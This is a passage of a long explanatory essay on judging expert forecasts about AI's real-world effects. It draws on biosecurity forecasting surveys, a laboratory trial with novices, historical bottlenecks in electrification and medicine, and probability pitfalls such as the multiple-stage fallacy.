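Most of the experts expected AI to reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to test OpenAI's o3, and found that it already matched the top virologists. AI had probably also reached a second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats. The respondents' forecast for an ability they considered dangerous was therefore about five years too late. Most of them were biologists predicting the progress of software, so in Ballantyne's terms they were trespassing.

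Their other answers drew on what they knew better. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their models' restrictions and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. In effect, the experts thought that governments and companies could create a bottleneck for attackers by making models and materials harder to misuse. Nobody has tested the 0.4% figure, and it depends on how well companies and governments would enforce the measures.

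### When specialists predicted a laboratory trial

The institute's second survey concerned AI's effect on people. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (2026), Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The table gives their median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

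| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

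The evidence for that ranking is weak, because the groups were small and their members disagreed widely. For the AI group, the virologists' median was 40%, against 20% for everyone else (p = 0.065). The superforecasters' median was 16%, against 40% for the two groups of experts combined (p = 0.239). Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their respondents, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. That makes the order more likely than not, but one trial with one main outcome cannot show that superforecasters are generally better at such questions.

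The virologists' mistake was also narrower than the ranking suggests. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI, but their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues, who ran the trial, later pooled the data and estimated a multiplier of about 1.3 for the core tasks, with a wide margin of error. This suggests that the virologists may have judged AI's contribution reasonably well but misjudged beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is at first. It is only weak evidence, because a ratio of two medians may not match what any individual virologist expected.

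In the trial, four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded. That is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 2 to 13%, so the median forecast of 27% was almost certainly too high for the trial's conditions. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, which is consistent with a rate of about 3 to 15%, a range that includes the median forecast of 12% for that group.

The trial's designers misjudged the individual steps as well as the overall result. When planning the trial's size, Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would raise novices' success rate from 53% to 58% in growing cells and from 58.5% to 85.5% in assembling DNA. In the trial, the clearest gain was in growing cells, and AI users had the higher completion rate at every tracked step except finishing the DNA assembly. An outsider who had asked these well-informed people where AI would help most would have focused on the wrong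 step.

An AI specialist and a biologist might also explain that failure differently. A biologist might blame *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people gain by doing a job rather than reading about it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found in the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. Advice from 2026 models was more accurate. Newer models could therefore help more if bad advice stopped many of the participants, but better advice may change little if a lack of manual skill would have stopped them anyway. Only another laboratory trial could show which is true.

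### How the forecasters changed their minds

Before they knew the result, the 77 respondents also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

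Parry and colleagues separately analysed the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. They were less worried than the full group from the start, but the difference is small compared with the disagreement among all respondents.

These small revisions are reasonable because the trial left out many things that affect whether someone causes an outbreak, such as whether anyone wants to. Respondents also estimated what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate was 0.7%, so they evidently thought a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk.

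The forecasts also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues interpret as growing consensus. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result. Some may have moved towards the group's view because others held it, so by Goldman's test the new agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may underestimate the growth, since respondents to the earlier survey predicted that an AI ability would arrive years later than it did. However, the trial's results are a reason to doubt that better test scores would raise the success rate by much.

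### Underrating the ability and overrating the effect

In the surveys, people from much the same professions made errors in opposite directions. They expected an ability to arrive years later than it did, but they also expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it appeared to. An outsider who corrects only the timing error may become too alarmed, because the 1.5% estimate assumed a strong link between test scores and danger. Someone who corrects only the error about how much AI helps novices may worry too little about how fast the models are improving.

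The errors may not cancel out. The surveys used different panels, and the trial covered only novices using mid-2025 models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study of computer-based biology tasks described earlier, novices with AI beat experts on several tests. The effect of AI on novices can therefore look large or small depending on whether researchers measure answers or laboratory work.

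A larger set of forecasts shows a similar pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI, but this time the superforecasters did worse. They gave the actual results on four tests of AI an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%.

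Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. All of these results could be explained by a general tendency among superforecasters to expect less change. That tendency makes forecasts more accurate when the question depends on building plants or training novices, and less accurate when it depends on test scores that are rising quickly. Superforecasters may be the better guide to whether an ability will change an outcome soon, and AI experts to when the ability will arrive, but the evidence for this comes from only a few questions.

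Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing one group over the other. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. An outsider without access to good forecasters can apply both rules in a few minutes and ask any specialist who departs from them to explain why. People who did well on the short-run questions did not share any particular view of the long-run risks, so a good three-year record is little help in choosing whom to believe about the next 75 years.

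Forecasters also overestimate effects outside AI and biology. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. On average, forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, and experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters. More confident forecasters were less accurate. But the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. An outsider should therefore expect a smaller effect than specialists predict, but take seriously their view of which of two advances will do more.

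AI systems may soon offer another source of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. In August, the review *AI forecasting in 2026* noted that professional forecasters still led individual AI systems on another leaderboard. Neither comparison shows how well AI judges the bottlenecks of an unfamiliar field.

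### Interests on every side

Money can affect what experts conclude as well as what they say in public. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded economic studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of this gap may come from companies choosing to fund studies of their better drugs, rather than from bias, but it is still large enough to make the source of funding worth checking.

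AI companies gain customers and investment when people believe that an advance will change everything. They also have a reason to play down dangerous abilities, since alarm may bring regulation. Investors profit from excitement about an AI company if they own its shares, or from doubt about it if they have backed a rival approach. People and firms already established in a field may dismiss an advance to protect their income or status, or exaggerate it to win public money for a response. Among critics, an organisation that works on AI risk may raise money more easily when people are worried, and a writer known for mocking AI hype may lose readers by admitting that an advance is real.

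Both sides of a dispute about forecasting can have a stake in it. In February 2026 the institute published a survey that included a question about when AI would outperform superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's summary left out qualifications in the full report. Good Judgment has a business to protect, and the institute runs the test that a striking result would make famous. Knowing these interests doesn't settle whether the summary was fair, but an outsider can compare it with the full report.

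When an outsider can't check a claim, it helps if people with opposing interests were involved in producing it. Funding for the novice trial came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks. The Forum might prefer to hear that AI gives novices little help, while Sentinel Bio has more reason to look for danger. Each had a seat on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance, so nobody could choose a more convenient one after seeing the data, and they declared no competing interests.

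Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. OpenAI had little to gain by publishing how often its agents fail at complex coding, and Langlotz, a radiologist, had little to gain by estimating that AI could greatly reduce the hours hospitals need from radiologists. An interest shared by a whole field is harder to correct for, because colleagues who agree may all depend on the same funding. Goldman warns that a research community may habitually exaggerate its findings to outsiders in order to win funding. The best remedy is to ask someone who competes with that community for the same funding, and to correct for that person's interest too.

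### Knowledge of a constraint or loyalty to current practice

Domain experts who say "it won't work here" may know about a real obstacle or may prefer the way they work now. The questions below help an outsider tell the difference.

| Question | Answer that suggests knowledge | Answer that suggests loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| When did your field first describe this constraint? | Before the advance, in a source that anyone can read | After the advance, in reply to it |
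| Has anyone ever skipped this step? | A particular case and what followed | "We have always done it this way" |
| Who could remove the constraint, and what would they need? | A named regulator, material or experiment | "People would never accept it" |
| What could happen in the next two years to change your mind? | An event that others could observe | Nothing, or a standard that keeps rising |
| Which part of your own work would you give to AI today? | A particular task, with its risks | None of it |

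The date when someone first described a constraint is often the easiest thing to check. Scannell and Bosley described the problem of poor tests for drug candidates in 2016, five years before AlphaFold2's predictions came out, so nobody invented it to belittle those predictions. However, the constraint may no longer hold. A constraint may also have been described only recently because nobody reached that step until AI made the earlier ones easy.

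Asking a specialist about skipped steps can reveal how much of a delay is a matter of choice. For example, the HIV drug saquinavir reached patients unusually fast during the AIDS emergency. A specialist who knows the subject could explain what made this possible and what risks it involved, while one who is only loyal to current practice may not have wondered about it.

AI researchers can be loyal to their own technology, so they should face equally awkward questions. An outsider can ask what users have to do after the system gives its answer, and whether the researcher has watched anyone in the field try to do it. The outsider can also ask which earlier advance mattered less than the researcher expected, and why. Someone who has followed an advance through to its results should be able to name one. A researcher who can point only to better test scores may be an excellent source on the next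 model's abilities, but has given no reason to trust their forecast of what those abilities will change.

A biased specialist can still be right. A radiologist who defends the payment rules out of self-interest may describe them accurately, and an AI enthusiast may be right that a rule is about to change. The questions are most useful for separating what anyone can verify in a specialist's answer, such as what a rule requires, from predictions about whether the rule will last.

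## When do arguments from bottlenecks go wrong?

A specialist can identify today's bottleneck correctly and still be wrong to conclude that an advance elsewhere does not matter. That conclusion depends on the other steps, their order and the people who carry them out all staying the same. If they do, a tenfold gain at a step with slack adds nothing to output. But people change all three, sometimes because the advance has made the change worthwhile.

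### The other bottleneck may not last

The historian Thomas Hughes borrowed the term "reverse salient" from the military, where it means a stretch of the front that has fallen behind the advancing line. In *Networks of power*, he applied it to the growth of electrical systems between 1880 and 1930. Thomas Edison's early power stations supplied direct current at a low voltage, which made distant customers expensive to reach. The power a wire carries equals voltage times current, but the power it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. Delivering the same power at a tenth of the voltage takes ten times the current and wastes a hundred times as much power in the same wire. Edison had to use thick, expensive copper wires or stay close to his customers.

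Edison tried a cheaper three-wire layout, new arrangements of generators, and storage batteries. These helped, but the solution was a rival system that George Westinghouse introduced in 1886. It used alternating current, whose voltage a transformer can raise for transmission and lower again at the other end. Millard explains in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* that alternating current was less safe but could travel long distances over relatively cheap wires. Someone who said in 1885 that better light bulbs would do nothing for people far from a power station would have been right about the bottleneck, but alternating current began to remove it the next year.

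According to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), inventors and businesses paid close attention to whatever was holding electric power back. Generators, transformers, light bulbs and motors each became the critical problem, and many people worked independently on each one. A well-known bottleneck therefore also shows where effort will go next.

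Ethan Mollick applies Hughes's idea to AI in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025). He and several co-authors had earlier coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for the uneven limits of AI, which may do well at a task people find hard and badly at one they find easy. One weakness can make strengths elsewhere much less useful. For over a year, models could condense a book into the text of a presentation, but they had to draw each slide by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could draw a whole slide, including the words, as a single picture. AI slide decks suddenly became useful, and users could have them in almost any style.

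A component can improve gradually and still produce a sudden change like this. If a slide has 50 words and a model draws each word correctly 98% of the time, only 36% of slides will be free of mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy per word, 95% will be. Mollick expects little warning of such jumps, but someone who had tracked errors per word, rather than usable slides, would have expected this one. The example also comes from one user's demonstration, and users couldn't yet edit the slides.

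Attention to a bottleneck doesn't guarantee a solution. Google could improve its own image model without permission, and it stood to gain from doing so. Drug companies, by contrast, have little reason to pay for the biomarkers they all need. Mollick also expects trials and regulatory review to keep limiting new medicines, however fast AI proposes them. A bottleneck is most likely to disappear soon if someone can fix it alone and profit from the result.

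### People may redesign the process

A step can also stop mattering because people rearrange the work around it. The economist Paul David made this point about electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article on why computers had done so little for productivity.

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but most early users replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In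 large plants, driving the shafts with a motor often cost more than using steam.

*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), a summary of David's article, reports that by 1900, two decades after Edison's light bulb, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light. A factory owner could reasonably have said that the source of power was not limiting output.

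The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, on a single floor, in lighter buildings that no longer had to support heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

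David argues that the delay occurred because it was unprofitable to replace factories that still worked. Architects and engineers in many industries and places also had to learn how to design the new kind.

The surge had other causes besides redesign. David and Wright point out that electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, companies were investing heavily in the 1920s, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise industrial wages by 50 to 70% relative to prices. Higher wages gave employers another reason to reorganise. Industries that electrified more tended to get more output from their capital, which suggests that electricity contributed, but nobody can say exactly how much.

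The history also supports people who argue from bottlenecks. Anyone who said in 1885 that electric motors would not soon transform factories was right for more than 30 years. Reorganising factories had its own bottlenecks, including the need for cheap power, new buildings and trained engineers. *Computer and Dynamo* warned against taking the comparison with computers too literally, and the same caution applies to AI. A firm that reorganises office work around AI may not need a new building, so it could move much faster than a textile mill did, but a hospital that needs new payment rules might not.

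New organisations are the best place to look for early signs of a redesign, because they have no old equipment or habits to protect. If firms founded after the advance organise their work differently and produce much more with the same number of staff, older firms' disappointing results are weak evidence of what the technology can do.

### One ability may improve many steps at once

A general ability can have a much larger effect than a study of any one step suggests. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a tenth of the time. Making one step five times as fast makes the whole job only 1.09 times as fast, so a separate study of each step would find that the improvement hardly matters. Even multiplying the ten speedups together would suggest a gain of only 2.3 times. But a model that makes all ten steps five times as fast makes the whole job five times as fast. The separate studies underestimate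 the gain because they miss that each remaining step takes up a larger share of the time as the others get faster.

Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports, are a real case. Mollick cites a project in which researchers used GPT-4.1, now an old model, to reproduce and update 12 of these reviews in two days. The same work would have taken people about 12 years of working time. The system screened more than 146,000 citations, read papers, extracted data and ran the statistics. It could not open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data, so the reviews still needed an expert.

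Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, and Mollick uses them to show how a small weakness can prevent full automation. But an advance can change a field enormously even if people are still needed for part of the work. If an expert had to spend a week on each review to fill the gaps, 12 weeks of work would still replace 12 years.

A forecast can also go wrong by counting only the steps that AI can improve now. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming and mathematics, which were the abilities people most associated with AI nine years later. An influential 2013 study of automation assumed that computers could perform only tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules.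 Later that decade, before language models and image generators arrived, economists described AI as a tool for cheap prediction.

Erdil applies this criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate that AI would raise American output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the roughly 20% of tasks, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumes that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would cut the total cost of these tasks by about 15%, making them about 17.6% more productive. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

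Erdil considers this reasonable for better versions of the language models of the time, but not for whatever AI can do in ten years. The answer depends heavily on the share of tasks affected and the share of those worth automating. If new abilities raised these to 60% and 50%, the same calculation would give about 5%.

Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in itself, starting with what the human brain needs to do it. One such estimate gives at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Erdil assumes that the computing needed to discover a suitable learning method is equally likely to fall within any of about 15 powers of ten, and that developers will cover three of them by 2030. That gives a 20% chance, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. These assumptions are explicit enough to dispute, but the result depends mostly on how wide the range is. The estimate is more useful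 as a reason not to rule out large changes than as a guide to when they will come.

Erdil also accepts that past trends are often the more reliable guide for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. An outsider should therefore rely on present evidence to predict what a current tool will do next year, but trust it less for a forecast ten years ahead. Even a very general ability may not cover every step, and the steps it misses then limit the gain.

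### A long list of steps can mislead

Sceptics often list everything that would have to happen before an advance could matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, warned in 2016 of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone gives each item on such a list a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a very small number. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won.

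The main mistake is to treat the stages as independent when they have a common cause. Suppose an AI tool needs six groups, including a regulator, insurers and hospital managers, to accept it. The tool has a 50% chance of being clearly good, in which case each group has a 90% chance of accepting it. Otherwise, each has a 10% chance. Before anyone has decided, each group's chance of accepting is 50%, but the first acceptance is strong evidence that the tool is good.

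| Group | Chance before anyone decides | Chance once all earlier groups have accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 82% |
| Third | 50% | 89% |
| Fourth, fifth and sixth | 50% each | 90% each |
| All six | 1.6% if multiplied | 27% |

Multiplying the middle column makes success look 17 times less likely than it is. Multiplying the right column gives the correct answer because each figure is conditional on the earlier acceptances. Yudkowsky observes that people struggle to imagine being surprised several times in a row and changing their minds enough each time.

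A list of required steps may also leave out other ways to reach the goal. If one route past an obstacle has a 30% chance of working, three independent routes give a 66% chance that at least one will. People are also reluctant to call anything 98% likely, for fear of sounding overconfident. If they give ten steps 80% each, the chance that all ten succeed is 11%, while at 98% each it is 82%. Someone who wants a low answer can get one by dividing the same process into more steps.

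Yudkowsky had ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of reviving frozen bodies. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman defended his method, which was to multiply the probabilities of the steps required. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had looked for other routes and found none that were likely. Businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete a purchase, with fairly good results. Listing the steps also reminds people of ways that a plan can fail. But Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine properly a situation in which the earlier steps have unexpectedly succeeded, and treats this as a reason for less confidence in the answer.

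Some chains are long, and multiplying the success rates of their steps works well when those rates come from records. A published success rate for phase 2 trials is already conditional, because it covers only drugs that have passed phase 1. Nobody has such records for the steps between a new AI ability and an outcome it has never produced, so it helps to estimate the final probability directly as well as step by step. If one method gives 2% and the other 30%, the outsider should look for a common cause that affects several steps, or a route to the outcome that the chain leaves out, before trusting either estimate.

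### Some people already have the other steps in hand

Most people may face a bottleneck that a few do not. Suppose 1,000 groups want to make something that requires a design and a workshop. Ten have both, 90 have only a workshop, and 900 have neither. If AI gives everyone the design, the 900 will correctly say that they still need a workshop, but the number of groups that can make the product will rise from 10 to 100.

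In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan disagree partly about which of these groups to watch. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that the slowest adopters, such as regulated professions, determine when AI has taken over every job. The first serious harm could come much sooner, because people with harmful or illegal aims don't wait for regulators or reluctant customers. Fast adopters matter for useful work too. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk given in October 2025, Toner expects organisations that adapt quickly to gain a large advantage, especially new ones without old procedures to work around.

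Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, replies that society can strengthen the other bottlenecks. If AI taught people how to make a dangerous virus, he would rather screen orders for the necessary materials and check customers' identities than stop AI development. It would also matter whether a lack of knowledge was what had been stopping people. Screening is a good answer to the threat from people who still have to buy the materials, but it does nothing about a group that already has them.

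Cotra then asks what should happen if a trial found that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox, before anyone had secured the supplies. Narayanan accepts that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence were strong enough and the pause would keep the ability from attackers, which it would not do if freely available models were just as good. So they disagree less than it first appears, and their disagreement depends partly on whether the warning would come in time.

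To answer a bottleneck argument of this kind, an outsider needs to know roughly how many people can already do the other steps. They can't estimate that from the average user's experience or a trial with novices. The number may be very small, and if none of those people want the outcome, the original argument still holds.

### Assuming that every bottleneck will give way

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they assume that because AI is improving quickly, it will soon overcome whatever stands in its way. In one version of this argument, AI will soon automate AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at. Toner thinks this may be right but sees several reasons why AI's abilities could stay uneven for a long time. Developers can train a model more easily on tasks where they can check its answers. Some jobs depend on information that is hard to give a model, some involve opponents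 who try to trick it, and others need physical experience.

Toner's example is a colleague who manages a research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The job involves using several awkward computer systems, following guidance that is partly out of date, and knowing whom to ask for an exception. None of this takes exceptional intelligence, but a model that learned the job might have to relearn it at another university. Toner argues that the order in which AI gains abilities, and the gaps between them, can matter as much as where the trend ends, but doesn't claim that AI will never manage such work.

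Enthusiasts can misuse probabilities in the same way as sceptics. If someone lists ten ways around an obstacle and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one works seems to be 65%. But if all ten depend on a regulator accepting a new kind of evidence, they may succeed or fail together, and the true figure could be close to 10%.

Cotra and Narayanan debate the most general form of the question, whether the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. Narayanan thinks it does. An AI system that books travel or drives a car has to learn from unusual situations, many of which come up only in real use. Collecting them takes time, and people don't want to suffer from the system's mistakes. Progress is slower where mistakes do more harm, so a tool that writes research reports can become useful sooner than one that spends its user's money.

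Cotra replies that a company might train a model on games, code and simulations until it needs only a little experience of a real job. In Cotra's illustration, ten million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real examples needed to learn a job from ten million to 10,000. A firm that handled 100 cases a day would take about 270 years to collect ten million examples, but 100 days to collect 10,000. Whether the speed limit matters therefore depends mostly on how well learning transfers from one kind of task to another, and neither of them knew of a good way to measure that.

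Narayanan and Cotra also interpret unreliable AI systems differently. Narayanan describes a gap between capability and reliability, where a system can often do a task but not dependably enough for real use. Cotra suspects that one or two missing abilities, such as noticing and correcting one's own errors, cause much of the gap. If so, a single improvement could make AI more reliable at many tasks, and the speed limit would behave like a reverse salient. If instead each job has its own unusual cases, developers will have to overcome the limit one job at a time.

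Narayanan says several developments would weaken the case for a speed limit. One is a small team building an agent that reliably shops or plans a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Another is a company developing a practical skill, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory. If staff at AI companies began to let AI lead teams and move large sums of money, that would also be strong evidence. By the same reasoning, Cotra's view would look weaker if every new kind of work kept requiring large amounts of fresh experience.

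The evidence since then partly supports each of them. AI has reached the top level in mathematics without learning on the job in ordinary organisations, but Narayanan's account would also have predicted faster progress there, because mistakes in mathematics do little harm and the answers are clear. OpenAI's agents still fail at many everyday research tasks, which fits the idea that real work is harder to learn. But they are improving quickly, and METR found that AI was probably already speeding up research at Anthropic. Cotra worried about this kind of progress, which happens inside a company before its effects appear elsewhere. An outsider therefore has good reason to expect delays in work where mistakes do serious harm and experience is hard to collect, but not to assume that the delays will last for decades.

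### What a sound bottleneck argument states

"The bottleneck is elsewhere" is too vague to test unless the person making the claim specifies which step limits the outcome, for whom, for how long, and what would remove the limit. In 1900, someone could have predicted that electric motors would do little for large factories with working steam engines as long as those buildings stayed in use, because the machines had to be arranged around the drive shafts. They could have added that cheap power from utilities and new factories with a motor on each machine would change this. That prediction would have held up well, and an investor could have used it to decide to watch new factories rather than old ones.

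A similar claim about radiology might be that better image-reading software will not replace American radiologists while Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading. Anyone can look up that rule, and the claim would no longer apply if the programs dropped it. The claim also doesn't apply to a country that has no such rule and too few radiologists to read its scans.

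People most often leave out how long the bottleneck will last, and this can decide whether the argument is useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that someone removes a bottleneck. It then has an 80% chance of lasting one year, a 33% chance of lasting five and an 11% chance of lasting ten. A hospital manager can rely on it when planning next year's budget, but a student can't rely on it when choosing a career.

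Specialists rarely know how long a bottleneck will last, but they can usually give a minimum. For example, a trial that follows patients for two years can't finish sooner unless regulators accept an earlier measure of success. A maximum is harder to justify because it requires knowing who is working on the problem and whether they are close to solving it. Someone who says a bottleneck will last should therefore be able to name the most serious attempt to remove it and explain why that attempt will fail or take longer than its backers expect.

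## How should one judge while the bottleneck is still unknown?

People often have to judge whether an advance matters before anyone knows which step limits the outcome. For example, a hospital must set next year's budget, and a government must choose which threats to prepare for. They can still judge well if they start from how similar advances turned out, give each possible bottleneck a probability, and update those probabilities as evidence comes in.

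### Start from a base rate

A *base rate* is how often things of a given kind have turned out a given way. An unusually careful one comes from medicine. For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983, in six major basic science journals, that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention, and checked what had become of each promise by October 2002.

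| Stage reached | Number | Share of all 101 | Share of those at the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% | 27% |
| At least one favourable trial | 19 | 19% | 70% |
| Licensed for use | 5 | 5% | 26% |
| Widely used | 1 | 1% | 20% |

*Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) gives the same counts. Nearly three quarters of the promises never reached a randomised trial, so most stopped well before a regulator could reject them. Because only five treatments were licensed, the underlying licensing rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

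Two decades may also be too short a time to wait. A 2008 study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues, which the cancer surgeon David Gorski quotes at length on Science-Based Medicine, looked at treatments that at least one very widely cited article, published between 1990 and 2004, had claimed to be effective. The median time from the first description of the substance to that article was 24 years, and the middle half of the delays ran from 14 to 44 years. Some of the 101 promises may therefore have been fulfilled after 2002, though probably not many, because promises that had led to no published human study within 10 to 12 years seldom led to one later.

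The 24-year figure combines two kinds of claim. The median delay was 44 years for claims that later research contradicted or weakened, often because someone had claimed a large new benefit for an old substance such as vitamin E. It was 17 years for claims that held up or went unchallenged, which is the better guide to how long a real advance takes.

*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post, objects to how the study chose its 32 treatments. An article needed at least 1,000 citations to count, which favours common and prominent diseases. Bone marrow transplants, antibody drugs for cancer and gene tests did not qualify. The study also began with treatments that had already become prominent, so it can show how long success takes but not how likely it is.

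### Why these cases may fit an AI tool badly

In the 101 articles, as in AI announcements, hopeful people promised a benefit that depended on later steps. That similarity is useful, but the two are otherwise a poor match.

Each article concerned one technology, whereas an AI tool may supply hundreds of laboratories with candidates. At least one candidate is then more likely to succeed, though the advantage is smaller if the candidates share a weakness.

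Many uses of AI need no trial or licence. Programmers and criminals alike can use a better coding model on the day it comes out, so a base rate from medicine greatly overestimates how long such uses take to have an effect. An AI tool that fails this year may also have a much better successor next year, whereas the promising findings of 1980 stayed as they were.

A minority of the articles had an author from industry, and these may be the ones that most resemble a company's AI announcement. Their findings moved into human trials about eight times as fast as the others, with an interval from 3 to 19. But companies may have backed the stronger findings, so their involvement may not have caused the difference.

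The reason for the low success rate also matters. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises*, describes the articles as very early-stage research and gives two possible explanations for why so few succeeded. Medicine may have been bad at carrying discoveries from the laboratory to patients, or the discoveries may have relied on too simple a picture of disease. AI that improves our understanding of the biology could raise the success rate if the second explanation is right, but would do much less if the first is.

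An outsider can deal with a poor match by using more than one comparison. For an AI system that designs molecules, one comparison is with the 101 promises, and another is with earlier tools that made chemists faster. If one suggests a 5% chance of a large effect and the other suggests 20%, the outsider can check whether the two figures would lead to different decisions, which they often don't.

### Spread belief over the possible bottlenecks

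Suppose a company announces an AI system that can choose in a day which wheat plants to cross, a job that used to take breeders a year. The outcome is the number of new varieties farmers can buy each year. Field trials and then official approval follow the choice of crosses. An outsider has read about the field, talked to a few breeders, and arrived at these probabilities.

| Step that limits output | Probability | Effect of the AI system on new varieties |
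|---|---|---|
| Choosing crosses | 0.2 | Output doubles, and then field trials become the limit |
| Field trials | 0.5 | Output rises by 5%, because slightly fewer candidates fail |
| Approval | 0.3 | No change |

The average gain is 0.2 × 100% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 0%, or 22.5%, but there is an 80% chance that the gain will be 5% or less and a 20% chance that it will be 100%. Somebody who hears only "about 22%" will expect a moderate improvement, which the outsider has ruled out. The outsider should therefore report the three cases and their probabilities.

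The average is still useful for some decisions. An investor with small stakes in many such companies can rely on it, because the gains and disappointments will roughly balance out. It is less useful to a seed merchant deciding whether to build a second warehouse, who will need either the whole warehouse or none.

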